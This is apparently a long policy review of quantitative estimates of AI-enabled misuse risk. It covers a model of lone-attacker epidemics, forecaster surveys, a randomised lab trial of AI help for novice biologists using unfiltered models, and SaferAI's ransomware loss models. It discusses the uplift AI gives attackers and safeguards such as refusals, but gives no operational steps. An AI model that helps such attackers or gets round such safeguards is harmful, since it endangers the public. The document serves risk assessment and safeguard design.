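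### Factors that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. The correct formula for the first two hurdles is

chance of passing both = chance of laboratory success × chance of operational success among those who succeed in the laboratory

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 science graduates would succeed in the laboratory, and 20% of all the graduates could handle the practical side. If the two abilities are unrelated, two people could do both. But the ten who would succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable and determined than the rest. If half of them can handle the practical side, five people could do both.

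Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out this problem, and Righetti responded by increasing the estimate of operational success for science graduates, based on judgement rather than calculation. One reviewer objected that the person who handles the science "may be terrible at operational security issues", and another found the two kinds of success too intertwined to estimate separately.

The attempt rate also depends on ability, because a person who expects to succeed in three months is more likely to start than one who expects to fail after a year. Righetti therefore gives biologists the highest attempt rate and suggests Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, as an example. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, partly because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite.

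Escalation involves a different kind of dependence, because all attackers face the same answer to whether any known virus within reach could cause an epidemic. If none could, no attack with a known virus would cause an epidemic. If one could, each attack would have a 40% chance (50% × 80%) of causing one. The overall 16% is an average of these two cases. A series of failed attacks would be evidence that no such virus is within reach, and a single epidemic would show that later attackers could cause another.

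### The same model with help from AI

The main AI scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory from about 1% to 11%. In another test, judges give AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams of three with only the internet averaged 3.5.

Righetti then changes the inputs as follows:

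- Laboratory success doubles to 40% for biologists, rises to 11% for science graduates, and rises to 1% for everyone else.
- The attempt rate doubles for science graduates and everyone else, because more people may try if they expect to succeed. It stays the same for biologists.
- Operational success stays the same. AI would help with planning, but the people who now reach this stage would be less capable on average than those who got there without AI. Righetti assumes that the two effects cancel out.
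- Escalation and deaths per epidemic stay the same.

The median number of able people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly risk rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The 90% range for the new risk is 0.15% to 12.75%.

The risk grows less than the number of people because most of the newcomers come from groups that rarely try. The table below shows the calculation, using the rounded inputs from the scenario's own table, including 26% operational success for the two larger groups. Its baseline numbers therefore differ somewhat from those in the earlier table.

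| Group | Able people before | Able people with AI | Attempts per million before | Attempts per million with AI | Attacks per year before | Attacks per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
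| All | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.057 |

At 20% escalation, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 1.1%, close to the simulated medians. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows ninefold, but their average attempt rate falls by almost a quarter because the share who are biologists drops from 16% to under 4%. Together, these changes lead to seven times as many attacks.

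Much of this increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the attempt rate. Some reviewers thought that assuming any rise in the attempt rate was too speculative. Without a rise, the yearly risk would still increase about fourfold, to 0.7%. If instead every able person had the biologists' attempt rate, it would be almost 7%.

It is also uncertain whether attackers would gain as much as the trial's volunteers, who would receive money and a laboratory and have three months to finish. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would continue for three. If only those people gained ten percentage points, average laboratory success among science graduates would rise to about 4%, and the yearly risk would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The model could also underestimate the risk, because people who keep trying for a year might gain more than ten points.

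Volunteers in the trial use AI models that answer risky questions without refusing, and the estimate assumes no new safeguards. These conditions are closer to those of an open-weight model without its safeguards than to those of a closed model. The epidemic model also has no separate factor for access to AI. It assumes that anyone with the money to attempt the attack can use a sufficiently capable AI model, which treats diffusion as complete from the start.

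In a second scenario, AI or another technology also helps people find a more dangerous virus. The number of able people doesn't change, but the chance of escalation rises to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The yearly risk rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 a year in the first scenario to 52,000.

### Which inputs matter most

Righetti also ran a sensitivity analysis, changing one or two inputs at a time. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million left the median below 33,000. Making both changes raised it above 100,000.

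The rounded inputs explain this pattern. Science graduates cause about a fifth of the attacks in the baseline, so a tenfold rise in their laboratory success raises the total only 2.7-fold. The higher attempt rate alone raises it about sevenfold. Together, the two changes raise the number of attacks by science graduates more than 300-fold and the total about 65-fold. An AI model that makes an attack easier could therefore add much more risk if it also makes more people want to attempt one, but a laboratory trial would measure only how much easier the attack becomes.

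Some inputs are also more uncertain than others. The 90% ranges for the biologists' attempt rate and for deaths per epidemic each span a factor of 100. Those for the number of biologists and their laboratory success each span a factor of ten, and the range for escalation spans only a factor of four. Halving the uncertainty about the number of biologists would hardly narrow the final range.

### The eleven reviewers

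In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti chose specialists with differing published views and paid them $1,000 each; the superforecasters received $400. All of them read a draft, gave their own range for each input, and saw the result the model calculated from those ranges. Their final estimates could differ from that result, and they could revise them again after seeing a summary of the other answers.

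| Yearly estimate | Righetti | Median of the eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The specialists expected a smaller effect. Their median estimate of the number of able people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median estimate of the yearly risk only tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. One wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor." Another thought AI might have a stronger effect than others expected.

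The close match between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers towards the draft. The reviewers also disagreed seriously in ways the medians don't show. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's, so at least one of them was badly wrong or far too confident. The review is better evidence that informed people found the model usable than that its result is correct.

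### Comparing the risk with a threshold

An AI company or government can compare such an estimate with a level of harm it has already decided is serious. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as $100 billion, according to the summary. In the first AI scenario, deaths rise by 12,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value the American government uses to weigh costs and benefits, that is about $105 billion a year. Righetti concludes that crossing the capability threshold would meet OpenAI's definition.

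Righetti later quotes a different definition, which requires either "thousands of people" dead or gravely injured or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The 12,000 deaths meet the first condition, but $105 billion falls short of the second. The reviewers' increase of 6,000 deaths also meets the first, although it is valued at only about $52 billion.

The dollar figure depends on the value assigned to each death. At $3 million per death, which Righetti also considers defensible for the whole world, the increase is worth $36 billion. Using means instead of medians raises the figure. If the simulated results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, mean deaths rise from about 8,000 to 58,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, that increase is worth over $400 billion, which would also meet the second condition.

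OpenAI's definition may not refer to average harm at all. As quoted, it describes a size of harm without saying how likely that harm must be. The 12,000 deaths are a yearly average. In almost every year nobody would die, but in a rare year an epidemic might kill millions. A company could reasonably treat a 1% yearly chance of such an epidemic as severe whatever the average, or decide that the probability is too low to act on.

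The UK government's National Risk Register places each danger on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Righetti puts the model's results on a similar grid, where the AI scenarios move an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into a more concerning category. Officials can see from such a grid that the first scenario makes the same kind of epidemic more likely, while the second also makes it deadlier.

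Righetti thinks a risk of this size justifies specific safeguards, such as filtering training data, blocking dangerous requests and limiting who can use certain abilities. Righetti compares this to car safety, where governments required seat belts rather than banning cars. The estimates are for the risk before any safeguards, so they show how much harm there is to prevent but not how much a particular safeguard would prevent.

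### Are such numbers good enough for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not act on forecasts that lack a sound basis. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor find none of these for human extinction caused by AI, because it is unlike anything that has happened, no theory predicts it, and success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

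Their argument about track records applies to any rare event. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will call a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too likely. Yet the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. So no one can tell from a superforecaster's good record on ordinary questions whether their 0.1% for an epidemic should have been 0.001%.

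They also argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open-weight models, and that a number based on intuition isn't such a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, and their objection applies only partly to lone attackers. Good data exist on how many people have the relevant degrees and how many people natural epidemics kill, and a trial can measure laboratory success. The objection is strongest for the attempt rate and escalation, because estimates of both depend heavily on judgement and multiply the other terms in the model.

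Righetti doesn't answer the essay point by point, but cites its advice that forecasters should explain their reasoning. The general reply is that companies and governments will have to decide about these AI models whether or not anyone produces an estimate, and that analysis can't remove all the uncertainty. Building a simple model at least makes people state their assumptions, so others can see where they disagree.

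That is a good reason to publish the model, but a weaker reason to rely on its exact results. The model's estimate of how many times AI multiplies the risk is more reliable than its estimate of the risk itself. If every attempt rate is six times too high, the true yearly risk is lower by the same factor with and without AI, so AI still raises it sevenfold. But the increase in median deaths falls from 12,000 a year to 2,000, valued at less than $20 billion, which could change a decision that depends on a fixed threshold.

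The figure for presidential assassinations supports both sides. Because Righetti published the steps, a reader can find the apparent mistake and rerun the model with a lower attempt rate. But the figure also passed peer review, and experience would not have exposed it, because decades would most likely pass without an attack whether the rate was one every hundred years or one every six hundred.

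## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics and a laboratory trial

Researchers can ask many informed people how likely an epidemic is and combine their answers, instead of modelling each step of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and judge forecasts, published such a survey in 2025, and Righetti used it for the attempt rate. That summer, a laboratory trial tested whether AI would help beginners do practical work in biology, as many of the forecasts assumed.

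### The 2025 survey

Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each person estimated the chance that an epidemic caused by humans would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated the same risk for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a specific capability by early 2026, and for several combinations of safeguards.

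| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Righetti's six-factor model gives 0.15% a year, but for a different event, because it includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths and counts only those caused by lone attackers.

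By these estimates, the two safeguards together remove about 90% of the added risk. The first legally requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The second requires developers to keep the leading models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their refusals. This second safeguard now looks much weaker than it did when the experts answered, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Screening would still work whichever model an attacker used, but the 0.4% estimate is for both safeguards together.

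The troubleshooting test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Williams and colleagues think AI had probably also reached another of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

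If the experts meant what they said, the early result should have changed their forecasts a great deal. For any one forecaster,

overall risk = chance of the ability × risk with it + chance of no such ability × risk without it

Someone who estimates the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI has the ability at 1.5%, can give AI at most a 20% chance of having the ability, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. After o3's result, that person should have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5%.

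The institute's next survey did not show this rise. After August 2025, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a very similar event in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But the first panel probably expected an AI model that could pass the test to be more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

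### How researchers pool the answers

The forecasters in the second survey disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

The choice of pooling method matters when answers differ this much. Suppose five experts give 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The second column of results shows what happens if the most worried expert says 30% instead.

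| Method | Highest answer is 10% | Highest answer is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | 0.34% |
| Ordinary mean | 2.3% | 6.3% |

The ordinary mean depends almost entirely on one person's answer, and that person may have misread the question or typed an extra zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that answer is, which is good if the answer is a mistake but bad if the person knows something the others don't.

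Discussion can help with this problem. Researchers typically begin by defining the event precisely, so that everyone forecasts the same thing. Each person first answers alone, which keeps the most senior or confident expert from influencing the rest. The researchers then show everyone the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and let people revise their own. An expert with an unusual answer may persuade the others or discover a misunderstanding. However, people also move towards the majority when the majority is wrong, so a narrower range of answers after discussion does not by itself show that the forecasts are accurate.

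### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

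Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial, because someone who wanted to construct a virus would need all three skills. The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

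| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. So few people succeeded that the AI group would have come out ahead if six of its members had finished instead of four.

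### What the trial could not rule out

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, the difference lies between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour of the AI group. The ten-point rise in Righetti's main AI scenario is therefore unlikely for mid-2025 models and tasks like these.

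The trial was too small because fewer people finished the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

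Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and a 1.3-fold uplift for the core tasks together. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. However, the AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably helped a little, and the trial makes a very large effect unlikely.

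The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the virus was a harmless one that is easier to make than influenza. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and might be better at using AI than the participants were. Two fifths of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

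### Bad advice from the models

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only by practice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND published another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

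In the molecular cloning task, participants could make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 20% of the 60 but 41% of the 29. If all 60 had made workable choices and succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

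Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The small effect in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the effect a newer model would have, but only another trial can show how much these improvements would help people in the laboratory.

A year after the trial ended, it was still the main evidence on the question. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* relies on it for laboratory work and contrasts it with a study of tasks done entirely on computers. In that study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked through eight sets of problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The difference between this result and the 1.4-fold uplift at the bench is a reason to be cautious about any risk estimate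 based on a written test. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also discusses the gap between such test results and an estimate of real-world risk.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to run the trial, proposes running a new one every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. METR argues that companies can tolerate such delays if they can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. Companies can't do this once they release an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come first. Another option is to test closed models of similar ability before open-weight models catch up, but a lag of a few months leaves little time to prepare and run an eight-week trial.

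### How the forecasters did

Before anyone outside the trial knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

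The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with the biosecurity experts' forecasts in between. The virologists may have done worst because experienced scientists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

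The ranking also depends on whether forecasts are judged by the success rates they predict or by the uplift they imply. The virologists were badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but their two medians imply a 1.3-fold uplift, which matches the trial's estimate after combining the tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. For a model that multiplies the existing risk by the effect of AI, the ratio matters more than the success rates. The trial couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold uplift, so it didn't refute any of the ratios in the table. It did refute the predicted success rates, since 4 successes among 77 people rule out a true rate of 27%.

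Participants in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists on the written test more than five years later than it did. Most of the second panel expected AI to be more useful in the laboratory than it was. These errors were in opposite directions, so no simple correction, such as doubling every forecast, would have fixed both.

### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, whether it starts with an attack or a laboratory accident. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people didn't change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

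The forecasters also estimated the risk under different results of a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (against 5% of those with only the internet), and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised the forecast only a little more than twofold.

These answers fit a simple pattern. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with beginners, because they come from accidents, states and trained scientists, and that the remaining 0.1 points are proportional to beginners' success in the laboratory:

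- at 5% success, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3%
- at 25% success, 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%
- at 50% success, 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that the forecasters gave

The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and medians from different questions don't have to fit together. The median for the least worrying outcome, 0.3%, is higher than the 0.2% median for the overall risk, which would be inconsistent if one person had given both. Still, the pattern suggests that the trial moved the median so little because most of the risk the forecasters saw didn't depend on what beginners can do.

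The forecasters didn't expect a large uplift soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Later findings by Rodriguez and colleagues make those figures look low. A repeat of the same size could hardly test the 7% forecast, because 7% of 77 people is only five or six.

### Why accuracy on the trial is weak evidence about disasters

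To find out who had forecast the trial best, Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. Forecasters had given ranges as well as single figures, and the scoring rule rewarded ranges that were both accurate and narrow enough to be informative. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

The 15 best forecasters of the trial disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. Their median forecast was 0.18% before they knew the results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat below that of the other forecasters. In the first round, a quarter of them gave 0.01% or less and another quarter gave 0.725% or more, which is over 70 times as high.

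That is understandable, because the trial tested only one of the things an outbreak forecast depends on. Someone can judge beginners' laboratory skills accurately without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic or whether a released virus would spread. The 12 questions also all concerned a single experiment. A person who expected the tasks to be very hard would have done well on most of the questions, so together they provide much less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

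Scoring the outbreak forecasts themselves would take far too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A year without an outbreak is 99.9% likely according to the first and 99% likely according to the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.009. After ten such years the factor is still below 1.1, and it would take about 330 to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. An outbreak next year would favour the second by 10 to 1, but the forecasts are meant to be useful before an outbreak happens.

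JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded that nobody can validate a model of a rare event that has never happened, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). JASON thought estimates were possible where rare events lie on a continuum with common ones. From the record of smaller attacks, it put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 at about 7% in ten years, or 0.7% a year, which is within Clauset and Woodard's range. This method can't be used for deliberate epidemics because there is no series of small ones to extrapolate from. A laboratory trial is a partial substitute because it measures something that should rise before the risk does.

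Forecasters can also predict outcomes that will be known within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The estimates cover catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Accurate forecasts on the nearer questions would be some evidence that the forecasters have good judgement about AI and its misuse, though cybercrime losses are even further removed from the death of a tenth of humanity than a laboratory trial is from an outbreak.

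### Nine predictions about a first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three other Harvard researchers. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that something has gone wrong and then ask what caused it. The paper focuses on how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, rather than on how likely one is. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen.

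In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that a major event is a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, areas that companies and government institutes already test for. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

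Predictions like these are easier to check than a yearly probability of 0.3%, because an attack with 50 victims is far more likely than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and a single attack would test several predictions at once. But they apply only if an attack happens. Ten years without an attack would not test them, but would be slight evidence against the highest yearly forecasts.

The prediction about the type of model is also harder to prove wrong than it sounds. It rules out only an attack aided by a well-protected closed model, and after a successful attack, many people would conclude that the model's safeguards must have been poor. To make the prediction properly falsifiable, someone would have to define good safeguards beforehand, for example by setting a maximum share of harmful requests that get through in an independent test.

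Investigators might also be unable to establish which model the attackers used, especially if the attackers ran a downloaded one and destroyed the records. If open-weight models turn out to be the main danger, AI's role in the first attack could easily remain unclear.

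## Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check than forecasts of deliberate epidemics, which have no series of past cases to compare against, because criminals attack companies every day and leave records such as ransom payments, repair bills and police reports. SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking tasks, has used such records to model how much AI could add to losses from cybercrime.

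### A pilot study of one stage

SaferAI began by studying a single stage of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how much an AI model would help a criminal group create malware and install it at a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

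The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. They put the chance at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

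That last range is wide because the experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, three people in one group settled on 55 to 60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is less neat and isolated than a puzzle. Both groups had read the same material. An uplift study might settle the disagreement, but more puzzles of the same kind would not.

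The study was also small. Only seven experts answered every question, and SaferAI discarded answers from two who had misunderstood. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### From one stage to a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attacks, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapon designs. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers favoured combinations that were common in the past and where they expected AI to help, and they measured all harm in dollars:

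expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Companies already calculate their own risk in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading framework, FAIR, which splits cyber risk into factors and simulates the expected yearly loss.

The scenario with the most published detail concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files by encrypting them until the victim pays. In this scenario, groups of about ten experienced criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and threaten to publish the stolen data.

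To count these groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, who use a ransomware operator's software to carry out attacks and share the ransom with the operator. They estimated that about ten of these affiliates, with a 90% range from 1 to 40, were groups of the right size that targeted such companies, used both forms of extortion and got in by the same route.

They estimated the number of attempts a group makes each year in three ways. A group's working hours would allow about 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a group together suggested 400. They settled on 200. The figure of 350 may be far too high because it assumes three to four successes a year for each member. Some of the evidence for that rate comes from LockBit, a large ransomware operation whose affiliates averaged about three victims a year, and elsewhere the model treats an affiliate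 as a whole group. If three to four successes are a group's total, the same calculation gives 35 attempts instead of 350.

An attack has nine stages at which it could fail, such as getting in, gaining wider permissions and spreading to other machines. The attackers have a 50 to 90% chance at each, but only a 6.4% chance of getting through them all. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay roughly $550,000. With the loss rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

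10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million. This is reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted worldwide in 2024. However, the check covers only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the loss in this scenario.

### Counts of cybercrime and their gaps

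The scenario implies 128 successful attacks a year, almost four times as many as the 33 biological attacks that Tin and colleagues found in fifty years, and it covers only one kind of ransomware attack on one size of company. If someone had counted 128 attacks, chance would make the count uncertain by only about 22 in either direction. Most of the uncertainty about cybercrime comes from organisations counting different things.

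In the British government's annual survey of businesses for 2025, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, equivalent to about 612,000 businesses. A survey can count attacks that nobody reported to the police, but only if the victim noticed them. This one also includes phishing, the sending of deceptive messages by criminals, so a single email can count as an attack. The figure fell from the year before because fewer small businesses identified phishing. They may have received less of it or become worse at spotting it.

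Chainalysis traces ransom payments in cryptocurrency, so its count doesn't depend on victims reporting them. But the count misses payments to accounts that nobody has linked to criminals, and it excludes the cost of recovery. If recovery everywhere costs four times as much as the ransom, as in SaferAI's scenario, $813 million in ransoms would mean more than $3 billion in recovery costs.

Companies hired by victims see only their own clients' cases. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers, put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while a survey by the security company Sophos put it at $1 million for the year. Coveware also says that about 30% of victims pay, but in Sophos's survey 56% had paid and recovered their data. Sophos's figures may be higher because it asked companies about their most serious attack.

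Failed attempts are even harder to count. One source gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculated that this would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal, so the source probably counted every automated scan or email. In their own model, an attempt starts only when a group tries to break into a particular company.

The baseline also has to describe a world without AI, so most of its data come from before criminals used AI widely. Newer figures are less suitable because they include AI-assisted attacks.

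### How AI enters the model

SaferAI linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. Neither benchmark suits every factor. For example, SaferAI used Cybench's cryptography puzzles as a rough guide to how well AI would help with ransom negotiations, because it had no better measure.

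Models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so SaferAI needed a rule for converting a score into a level of ability. It ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system in the data had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113. SaferAI therefore treated the system as if it could solve tasks 1 to 14. This is a crude measure, because the system had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved one of the hardest in the set.

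Nine security experts then estimated ten factors of the ransomware scenario at five levels of ability, making 50 estimates each. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed and revised their estimates. According to SaferAI's follow-up article, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

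SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one box to another means that the second depends on the first. Arrows run from the benchmark score to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the other factors, so entering a new score changes all of them. The chance at each stage applies only to attackers who passed the stage before, which allows for the kind of dependence between hurdles that complicated Righetti's model. If either of two methods would get an attacker through a stage, the network combines them:

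chance that at least one works = A + B − A × B

With chances of 50% and 40%, the result is 70%, provided that the methods fail independently.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. In each run, the computer picks one expert and draws every value from that person's ranges, because mixing answers from different experts would hide the fact that some experts are pessimistic about everything.

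### The ransomware scenario before and after AI
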